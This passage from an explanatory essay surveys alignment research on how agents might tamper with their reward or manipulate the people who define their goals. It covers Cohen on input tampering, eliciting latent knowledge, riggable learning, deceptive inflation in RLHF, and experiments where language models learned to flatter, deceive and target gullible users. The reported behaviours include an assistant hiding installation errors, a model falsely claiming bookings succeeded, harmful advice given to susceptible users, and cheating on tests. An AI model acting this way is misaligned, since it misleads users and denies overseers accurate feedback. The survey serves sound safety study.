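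| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human | The agent does one narrow task by habit |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its design makes it pessimistic, or keeps it close to imitating people |
| It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | Its whole world is a chessboard |
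| It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about its next few rewards, or it no longer learns |
| With a rich enough range of actions, it can probably gain lasting control of its reward | Its operators seal it in a room, along with the person who rewards it |
| It can beat less capable opponents where winning is possible | It isn't much more capable than the people opposing it |

The chess exception explains the third assumption. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says a chess program would probably never consider the proximal model, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and records the results. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so mentioning them makes a hypothesis only slightly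 more complex. The pointer to User2 adds little complexity for the same reason.

One of the interviewers suggested putting the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would learn a revised proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He conceded that this makes the proximal model slightly more complex and leaves the distal one unchanged. Enough such additions might make the agent ignore the proximal model, and he would like people to investigate this. In the example with a million steps, a complexity difference of about 17 bits would make the test not worth running, since 2¹⁷ is roughly 131,000. But a clever agent can look for tests that give up less reward, and the less a test gives up, the more bits the designer needs.

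Turner's argument that training doesn't by default make an agent care about reward is an objection to the first assumption. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what raises the score, then use that knowledge in the rest. He thinks this is deliberate reward maximization, whatever one calls it, and that an agent that has learned the strategy in one setting would at least consider it in others.

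The first half of this reply is convincing, since an agent that couldn't treat its score as evidence about its task would fail at the games. The second half is weaker, because the agent might have learned to work out what counts as winning a game without ever treating the machine that stores the score as part of one. People who are good at video games mostly don't open up the console to change their score. Cohen would say that humans are a poor guide because they have many drives that didn't come from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues observed o3 moving toward its grader's preferences, which gives Cohen's view some support, but that behavior is far from running experiments on its own reward channel.

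Several of the other assumptions can fail by design, and Cohen has constructed agents that violate one or another of them. He worries that people will also build agents without trying to violate any. He put the chance that at least one assumption would fail in every dangerously advanced agent of this kind at 10%, and he says he biased his estimates toward optimism. The 10% figure is his judgement and is not derived in the paper.

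### Restricting what the concept may use

Yudkowsky discusses a few ways to make an AI learn about the strawberry anyway. One is conservatism, in which the AI aims for outcomes that resemble the approved training examples as closely as possible, including how they came about. If User1 bought every strawberry at the same supermarket, the AI goes to that supermarket and buys the same brand. It has no reason to make plastic fruit, because nobody did that in training. This seems a good defence for errands that people have already run many times, but it gives little guidance on tasks that nobody has done before, which are the ones people would most want a very capable system to do.

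A more specialized approach limits which causal links the concept may use. The designers require a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the button, and don't allow the learning algorithm to route that relation through its model of User2 or through forces acting on the button. With the earlier numbers, they tell the AI to treat 2% of the labels as noise and to leave 14,100 bits of predictable error unexplained.

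An AI that is forbidden to mention User2 may still learn the most accurate concept in a different form. It could learn a very complicated property of the object itself, such as having a surface that reflects light in one of a long list of ways. If the list contains exactly the surfaces that fool User2, the property is in effect a model of her, and it would still fit the AI's experiments best.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this is hopeless. An algorithm might detect when a concept about the object starts to include information about User2, or strong penalties might force all such information into the part of the model that represents her. The designers could also wait until the AI has learned "strawberry" well enough and then stop the concept from becoming more complex. He suggests testing these ideas in a toy problem much like the apricot one, but with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes,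 including new kinds after training. Limiting complexity has the advantage that it doesn't require detecting information about User2 in the concept. But the designers have to choose the right moment, because a concept limited too early might accept any small red object.

The AI could also ask which concept its designers meant. It has to describe the case in words or show it from enough angles, because if it only presented the object, User2 would approve a fake that fools her. For instance, it could ask whether a plastic object that everyone will mistake for a strawberry would count, and User2 could easily answer no. (What a person values can be ambiguous in ways that no such question settles, but the strawberry was chosen as a goal that people understand well.) The method works only if somebody gets the AI to include the fact that would change User2's mind, which in this case is that the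 object is plastic, as the AI knows.

### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI to report what it knows. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organization that works on the theory of AI alignment. In its example, an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

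Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People watching the predicted video couldn't tell, because it would show a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor probably couldn't forecast the video correctly without representing the tampering internally. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

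The designers give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it to answer questions. They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the right answer, such as videos in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases where people would be fooled.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. The predictor's graph might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human graph has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". Two ways of answering questions then fit the training data:

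- A **direct translator** takes the predictor's own conclusions and converts them into the human variables. It looks up which point in space holds the diamond and reports whether that point is inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** passes along only the actions and the video, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The direct translator corresponds to "strawberry" and the human simulator to "what User2 takes for a strawberry". In the training cases people are right, so the two give the same answers. Once the SmartVault can fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people made even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits that data better because it reproduces the mistake.

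Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case. They look for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. They argue that a sound method shouldn't fail on a predictor that uses a Bayes net, even if such a predictor is unrealistic.

The center then held a contest for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that nobody knows how to do direct translation, and that a search for any mapping between the two graphs may find the human simulator instead. One proposal described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two imagined worlds that look identical on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, while in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must answer identically in both worlds, so the proposal rewards answers that differ between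 them. This exposes a pure simulator without anyone having to know which world is real. However, the network could pass without answering truthfully if its answers depended on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the voltage in a wire.

### Why two sensors agree

Both the contest proposal and the original training method evaluate a network by its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* instead tries to look inside the predictor for the reason its observations agree with each other. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally after four steps.

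Imagine scientists who know none of this and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this happen on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. Then they train a model that predicts the readings and reproduces this pattern.

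Suppose the model fills a large grid at random and runs the rules. A crude explanation of its output treats every cell as independent, and so predicts that A and B will fire together only by chance. In a better explanation, the five cells of a glider sometimes appear at random, the path ahead is often empty, and the glider then passes A and reaches B after 25 × 4 = 100 steps. This explains a rate of about 0.004%, which is far above chance but still too low. To decide whether a new reading came from a glider, one checks whether each part of the explanation was true on that occasion, namely that the five cells appeared and the path was clear.

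The scientists don't need to understand the explanation, because the method is meant to be automatic. It also has to handle rival causes. For example, gliders might account for 99.99% of the correlation, and a different pattern, the acorn, for the rest. The scientists set a threshold, say 99.9%, and search for any explanation that covers at least that much of the training data but doesn't apply to the new case. If they find one, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. They always flag an acorn, because an explanation that leaves acorns out still passes the threshold.

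This removes the pressure to fit the strawberry concept to User2's mistakes. A learner that minimizes total error reduces its error with every mistake it predicts, whereas an explanation that has to cover only most of a correlation can leave out the banana peel. But fakes must be rarer in the training data than the share of cases the threshold lets an explanation leave out. If 2% of the apparent strawberries were plastic and the threshold were 99.9%, a valid explanation would have to include the plastic ones.

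The same rule rejects unusual gliders. A "glider gun" is a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and if none appeared in training, the explanation that gliders form at random doesn't cover its output. The scientists' detector therefore flags anything unfamiliar, even when a glider is present. To fix this, they could try to identify the latest common cause of the two sensor readings. A glider that passes both sensors is such a cause however it formed, whereas the random starting grid is an earlier cause. An explanation would then have to account for each sensor's reading on the new occasion as well as for the usual correlation. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know whether this will work, or even what it means in general to explain a correlation on a single occasion.

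Splitting the explanation artificially would also make the method flag every new case. Every new case has some property X that was rare in training. One can split the standard explanation into "X is true and a glider travels from A to B" and "X is false and a glider travels from A to B". The second part alone covers nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the method would flag that case. The center hopes that a precise theory of explanations will rule out such splits, but it doesn't yet have one.

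If these problems could be solved, the AI could identify a strawberry by finding the usual reason why a certain shape, colour, smell and flavour occur together, and then checking whether that reason applies to the object on the plate.

| Object on the plate | Does it count? | What explains its properties |
|---|---|---|
| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | Ordinary growth, and the fact that objects tend to stay as they are |
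| A convincing imitation from a laboratory | No | Somebody copied the look and taste |
| A replica that matches a strawberry atom for atom | No | A copying machine brought the properties together |
| A berry from a plant with a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Sequencing and synthesis brought the genes together |
| A strawberry that somebody smashed and rebuilt | Probably not | The rebuilding restored the properties |

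If no robot picked fruit in the training data, even accepting the robot's strawberry depends on solving the glider-gun problem. The piece's author first thought the verdict on the atomic replica was a bug, but he came to think it was right. If he asked an AI to move him across town, he wouldn't want it to kill him and build a perfect copy at the other end. The strictness is also useful to a designer, because accepting a fake strawberry gives the AI a reason to make more of them, while rejecting an edible one just wastes a strawberry.

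Researchers have so far tested only simpler versions of this problem. On the four measurement-tampering datasets from 2023, the best methods Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines in most cases but didn't reach the maximum score. Such datasets are also fixed, so no agent is searching for a trick the detector misses.

### Treating a statement as something somebody said

Language models raise the same question on a much larger scale, because nearly everything they learn comes from people's statements. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system under development at LawZero, a research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They propose rewriting the training data to attribute each claim to its source. For example, "Newton has an apple" becomes "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The rewritten sentence can be true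 even if Newton was lying, and whether he had an apple becomes a latent variable that the system has to infer.

They call this contextualization. In their example, someone floods the internet with the claim that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would come to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make it more likely to do so. A model trained on the contextualized text would learn more about the people who say such things, without having to change its view of the Earth. For the strawberry, the corresponding data would be "User2 pressed the button at noon", and the system would have to infer what was on the pedestal. The part of the model that represents User2 would then account for User2's mistakes, as Yudkowsky wanted, and predicting them would no longer change what "strawberry" refers to.

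The Scientist AI isn't supposed to run experiments like the one with the piece of paper, either. Its central component, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to statements. Fornasiere and colleagues require that its training never depend on what its predictions cause in the world, a property they call consequence invariance. An estimator trained this way gets no credit for making a prediction come true. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, the system averages over them and doesn't seek evidence to decide between them. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent tests its models whenever it would give up little by doing so, and an agent of this kind would violate that assumption.

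Predictions can still influence the events they are about. To deal with this, Fornasiere and colleagues plan to ask the estimator, during training, how likely an event would be if it gave each of many different answers. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. They say that much of the system remains to be built, and their overview reports no experiments.

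It is less clear that contextualization makes the system find the right latent variable. Users would question the Scientist AI in a "fact mode", using the wording that the training data reserves for known information. Annotators have to decide which training statements count as known, and if they make systematic mistakes, the estimator could learn to predict what they would have accepted as fact, which would make it a human simulator again. Fornasiere and colleagues partly guard against this with a second component, the generator, which proposes explicit causal explanations that people can inspect. For example, a person could read that the object on the pedestal came out of a plastics factory, even if they couldn't tell by looking at it.

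LawZero also wants to use the estimator as a guardrail that judges whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Even if the estimator has no goal of deceiving anyone, the AI it checks could search for plans that get past it. If the estimator counts some plastic strawberries as real, a thorough enough search may find them.

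## Learning a goal from reports the agent can influence

A plastic strawberry fools User2 because of what she already believes about strawberries. The AI could also change those beliefs instead of faking the object. If it convinced her that plastic strawberries count as strawberries, her next label would be sincere, but it would report an opinion the AI had given her.

This is a particular problem for an agent that keeps learning what people want while it works. Its goal depends on what a reporter tells it, and what she tells it depends partly on how it has treated her. (A reporter is a person whose reports help define the goal, not the neural network that Christiano and colleagues call by that name.)

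### Four ways to influence a reporter

Suppose a household robot buys fruit for a woman who rates each delivery. Her rating comes near the end of a chain:

fruit → what she sees → what she believes → her rating → what the robot receives

Her rating also depends on what she wants, since two people with the same beliefs about a pear can rate it differently. The robot therefore has four things it could change.

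| What the robot changes | What it might do |
|---|---|
| What she sees | Place every pear with its bruised side down |
| What she believes | Tell her that brown patches are a sign of quality |
| What she wants | Talk her out of caring whether fruit is fresh |
| What reaches the robot | Turn two stars into five before storing the rating |

She can turn the pears over, ask a greengrocer about the brown patches, and compare the rating she gave with the stored one. Checks like these don't help if the robot has changed what she wants, because then her rating is accurate, she knows the facts, and she really is satisfied.

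*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (tom4everitt, Ward and colleagues, 2023) argues that feedback from people can create an incentive for all of this. A person has to observe what an agent does before she can judge it, so the agent's behaviour influences her preferences, which in turn influence her feedback. Her preferences therefore lie on a causal path from the agent's decisions to its reward, even if the interaction lasts a single step. For example, a system that recommends posts may collect more likes by making its users emotional.

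One proposed defence is a second AI that advises the reporter, perhaps by pointing out errors in a convincing summary. This makes her harder to fool, but tom4everitt and colleagues note that the agent can still influence her reports through her preferences. The agent also gains a reason to deceive the adviser, and the two AIs might cooperate to manipulate her.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

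Demski separates two problems in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The first, the easy problem of wireheading, is to stop an agent from hacking whatever supplies its rewards. Dewey's observation-utility agent solves this problem by judging plans with its current utility function.

That works if the designers have a utility function to install. If the robot is meant to satisfy a person, the function has to include something like "how much she likes the plan", and Demski points out that an agent can usually manipulate whatever defines this. He calls this the hard problem of wireheading. A robot whose utility function counts the stars she gives would protect that function but still flatter her to get more stars. Telling it to pursue "what she wants" doesn't solve this either, because the robot learns what she wants mostly from what she says.

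Demski also considers agents that take whichever single action a person would approve of most, without planning to raise her approval over time. Such an agent would have no reason to influence her now so that she approves more of its later actions. But it relies on a learned model of her judgement, which may be wrong, and it has to compete with agents that do plan ahead.

Another option is to ask people about the agent's hypotheses about its goal. Demski's example is a system that learns what bridge-building means from labelled cases. As with the strawberry AI, the labels also fit a rival hypothesis, that the goal is "whatever people labelled as bridge-building". He suggests asking people about imaginary worlds with no one there to label anything. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, and its wording of an imaginary case could itself influence the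 answer.

### Apples or pears

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The woman wants either apples or pears, with equal probability, and the other fruit is worth nothing to her. The robot can deliver 10 units of value if its goal is apples but only 4 if its goal is pears, perhaps because pears are out of season. The robot treats whatever she says as the truth about its goal.

If it asks her honestly, it expects ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7. If it persuades her to say "apples", it gets 10 − 1 = 9 after subtracting 1 for the time and effort, so it persuades her.

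Now suppose persuasion can't count as evidence, so the goal remains whatever she wanted before the robot spoke. After persuading her, the robot still doesn't know what she wanted then. Its best guess is to bring apples, which are right half the time, so it expects ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 − 1 = 4.

| What the robot does | If whatever she says sets the goal | If only her original wish counts |
|---|---|---|
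| Asks honestly and delivers what she says | 7 | 7 |
| Brings apples without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Persuades her to say "apples" and brings them | 9 | 4 |

Honest asking wins in the last column because it is the only option that tells the robot anything about her wish.

The incentive to persuade comes from the difference in how much the robot can deliver under the two goals. If it could deliver 10 units in pears as well, asking honestly would yield 10 and persuasion would waste effort. When it can deliver only 4 in pears, it gains from persuasion as long as the effort takes less than 3 units off its total. Even unreliable persuasion can be worthwhile. If she states her real wish whenever persuasion fails, the robot gains by trying as soon as it expects to succeed more than one time in three.

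### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave exact definitions for this kind of steering. In their model a reward function R scores a complete history h, which is the full list of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is a rule P(R | h) that gives the probability of each reward function once the history is complete. The agent chooses a policy π, a way of acting, to maximize

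V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

where the sums run over histories and reward functions. The history appears here both as the thing that R scores and as the evidence that selects R. A policy can therefore raise V by getting better results, or by steering the process towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the average reward function it arrives at,

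Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is **riggable**. When the fruit robot asks honestly, the average is half "apples" and half "pears". When it persuades her, the average is all "apples", so its learning process is riggable.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment μ alone determines the probability of each reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in:

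P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent can affect how much it learns about such a goal, but it can't change the goal. A process without this form is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker goal is worth 10 and the doctor goal is worth 1. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents.

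| What the child believes | What kind of process this is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns something that was already true by asking either of them. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, even though neither parent has lied or changed their mind.

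When the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent it asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine the goal.

An agent's influence over its goal can be harmful even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally also decides which side it wants to win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that reverses its goal but not its side. Each goal still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

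Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour, provided the model can include enough possible environments. The equivalent process can have strange goals, however. For the child with independent parents, one such process assigns the environment where both say "banker" a goal of 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. The chess agent's process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and the agent still plays to lose.

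### A loss under every goal

A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse by every goal it considers possible. For example, if she wants apples, the fruit robot scores 9 by persuading her and bringing apples, and 10 by bringing them without a word. If she wants pears, the scores are −1 and 0. Persuasion scores 1 lower in both cases, but the robot chooses it because it makes "apples" the goal used for scoring.

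Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process could select. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. A riggable process may not lead to such a loss with the particular rewards it has, but there is always some way of relabelling its reward functions that would make the best policy accept one. (A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others and leaves the rest of the process as it was.)

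Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a four-by-three grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. It could visit either parent first to learn its goal, and if it asked neither, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor. They treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

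| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

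In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer sets its goal only if the agent hears it. In the second row, the agent knows that asking would give it the doctor goal, so it doesn't ask. A designer who watched only for agents that pressure people would miss this behavior, because the agent never speaks to anyone.

Rigging can also look like an ordinary request for information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private section of a forum and gets rewarded for admitting users who have the right to enter. The bot checks whether users have this right by asking for a password, "Fidelio". It could include the password in its question, and every user would then pass.

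The definitions describe what to aim for, but following them strictly has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To build an uninfluenceable process, designers must work out a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple version, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people comparing outputs don't see everything the model did, as when a coding assistant does much of its work in the background.

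Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s. If a rater sees everything, the usual model of her choices says that she prefers s to s′ with probability

σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ turns any number into a probability and β describes how consistent her choices are. Enough comparisons then reveal G up to a constant, which is sufficient to find the best policy. A rater who sees only an observation o has to guess what happened. If B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′, she judges o by the average of G under that belief. When the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF therefore learns

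G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

which measures how good s looks to her.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, but the assistant can add a command that discards errors. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean that the assistant never tried, or that it hid a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that not trying is worth 0, an openly reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −6. If the rater thinks a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure with probability p, she values it at −6p. Hiding the error then looks better to her than reporting it whenever p is below 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues ran a version of this example with simulated raters, the assistant switched away from hiding errors exactly at the threshold they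 had calculated.

They call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater because it makes her overestimate its results more than she otherwise would. They also define overjustification, a failure where the agent corrects an underestimate but loses more by doing so than the correction is worth. If the rater suspects that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may fill the log with details she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is well informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

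They prove that these are the only two ways such training can go wrong when events fully determine the observations. More precisely, suppose a policy that scores highest under RLHF isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't score highest under RLHF. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

The designers could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, though their analysis attributes one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the rater's comparisons can't show how she values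 the two cases separately, and even a reward function that puts an enormous value on discarding errors would fit all her choices.

With real raters, the designers don't know these beliefs, which vary from person to person, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues also leave out assistants that describe their own work. An AI that manages someone's savings and assures her they are growing does more than limit what she sees, because she also has to judge its assurances.

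### Preferences that the agent changes

These models keep the reporter's values fixed, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets them change. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

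Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a cognitive state θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event can get different rewards before and after θ changes.

Their simplest case is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. In his original state, Bob scores this at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it at +100. If the AI does it at each of H steps and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is

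−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

which is positive from three steps on. The AI therefore converts Bob, though none of his scores is insincere. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this when they use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time.

They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a fault in each.

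| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Those at the end | Bob's original objection counts for nothing |
| Those at the start | The person can never change their mind, or the AI pushes them into a life they come to hate |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping them develop further |
| Those at each moment, if the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
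| Those at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and still has some reasons to influence people |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, with the AI acting only if none would prefer inaction | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

The example of a hated life comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that serves his original ambition keeps pushing him to write even after his preferences have changed.

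Making the agent less far-sighted removes some incentives and leaves others. An agent that looks only two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob. But clickbait brings a recommender immediate reward, and the recommender has to look further ahead to account for the loss of users' trust. Knowing people's preferences better wouldn't settle the question, since Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designers know all the possible preferences and how they change.

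### Which influence is legitimate

People often want others to influence them. They pay teachers and therapists to do it, and Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant. A fruit robot that could never influence its owner's choices couldn't tell her that the pears had gone soft.

The definitions of Armstrong and colleagues allow for this. If the robot's goal is whatever she says, a true remark about soft pears can change that goal just as flattery can. If the goal is instead what she would choose knowing the condition of the fruit, the remark leaves the goal unchanged and helps her state it. But the designers have to decide which facts she should know, and a robot that selects the facts can steer her without saying anything false. It could mention the soft pears but not the worms in the apples, much as the child chose which parent to ask.

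Another approach is to define manipulation. Tom Everitt (tom4everitt) and colleagues mention a definition of it as influence that is both intentional and covert, where covert means include appeals to a person's biases and emotions. In a comment on their post, Chris Lakin objected that anything can trigger somebody's biases, so it is hard to say what is covert without relying on subjective or arbitrary standards. Everitt replied that he meant roughly influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation. Lakin preferred to compare people to bacteria, which admit some things through channels in their membranes and can be harmed by things that pierce the membrane. Everitt doubted that this would help much. Manipulative and honest sentences both enter through the eyes and ears, so the membrane would have to be defined in a way that distinguishes them.

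Carroll and colleagues think that the mathematical structure of a situation may not be enough to tell whether influence is desirable. Suppose the AI had instead been getting Bob to exercise, which he disliked at first and later loved. The scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve. So anyone who wants an agent to teach without manipulating has to add a judgement that can't be derived from the scores. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which influence is desirable.

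### Models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a language model can learn this kind of influence. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, the users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of what users liked.

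| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
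| Questions about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, though the model found it only through random variation in its answers. These cases cover several ways an agent can influence a reporter. The booking assistant exploited the fact that users couldn't see the tool fail, while the advice-giver influenced their beliefs.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The other users' feedback favoured appropriate answers. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them bad advice and treated nearly everyone else properly. It still did this when the descriptions were less explicit about gullibility.

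Training can reinforce harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users are susceptible to it, because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the model gains one point for encouraging a susceptible user and loses one for encouraging anyone else. If it had to encourage everyone, it would lose 0.96 points per user on average, and training would soon stop the behaviour. If it can encourage only the susceptible users, it gains 0.02 points per user on average.

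Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm in two ways. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this had little effect. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned a subtler tactic. It stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

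Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem, so a developer who relied on them might have released the model. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot less harmful.

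The researchers also let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even where that meant misreading the situation, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so this doesn't prove intent.

Later results from larger models partly support these findings, although they involve automatic graders instead of users. Harmful habits often carried over between the four settings, and in Anthropic's 2025 study, cheating on programming tests likewise came with sabotage elsewhere. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested in 2026 acted on what it had read about its grader's preferences. A model that used information about its users in the same way could tailor its answers to what each user would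 reward.

The 2024 experiment had no real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would be unethical. Williams and colleagues therefore cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a user's own messages can reveal which tricks will work on that person. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

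## Counting only evidence from before the agent acted

A chatbot can learn which tricks work on a user because her feedback keeps counting while they talk. Its designers could instead collect all the feedback before launching the agent. The goal would be whatever this record of stored percepts or reports implies. This is a time-ordering constraint, a rule that only evidence from before a set moment counts. The agent could still flatter the user or hold down her button after launch, but doing so would not change its goal.

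In the terms that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues introduced, this makes the learning process uninfluenceable. Let D be the closed record and h the complete history, which begins with D and goes on to include everything the agent does and observes. Then

P(R | h) = P(R | D)

for every reward function R. The agent's actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't make one goal more likely than another.

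### The price of a closed record

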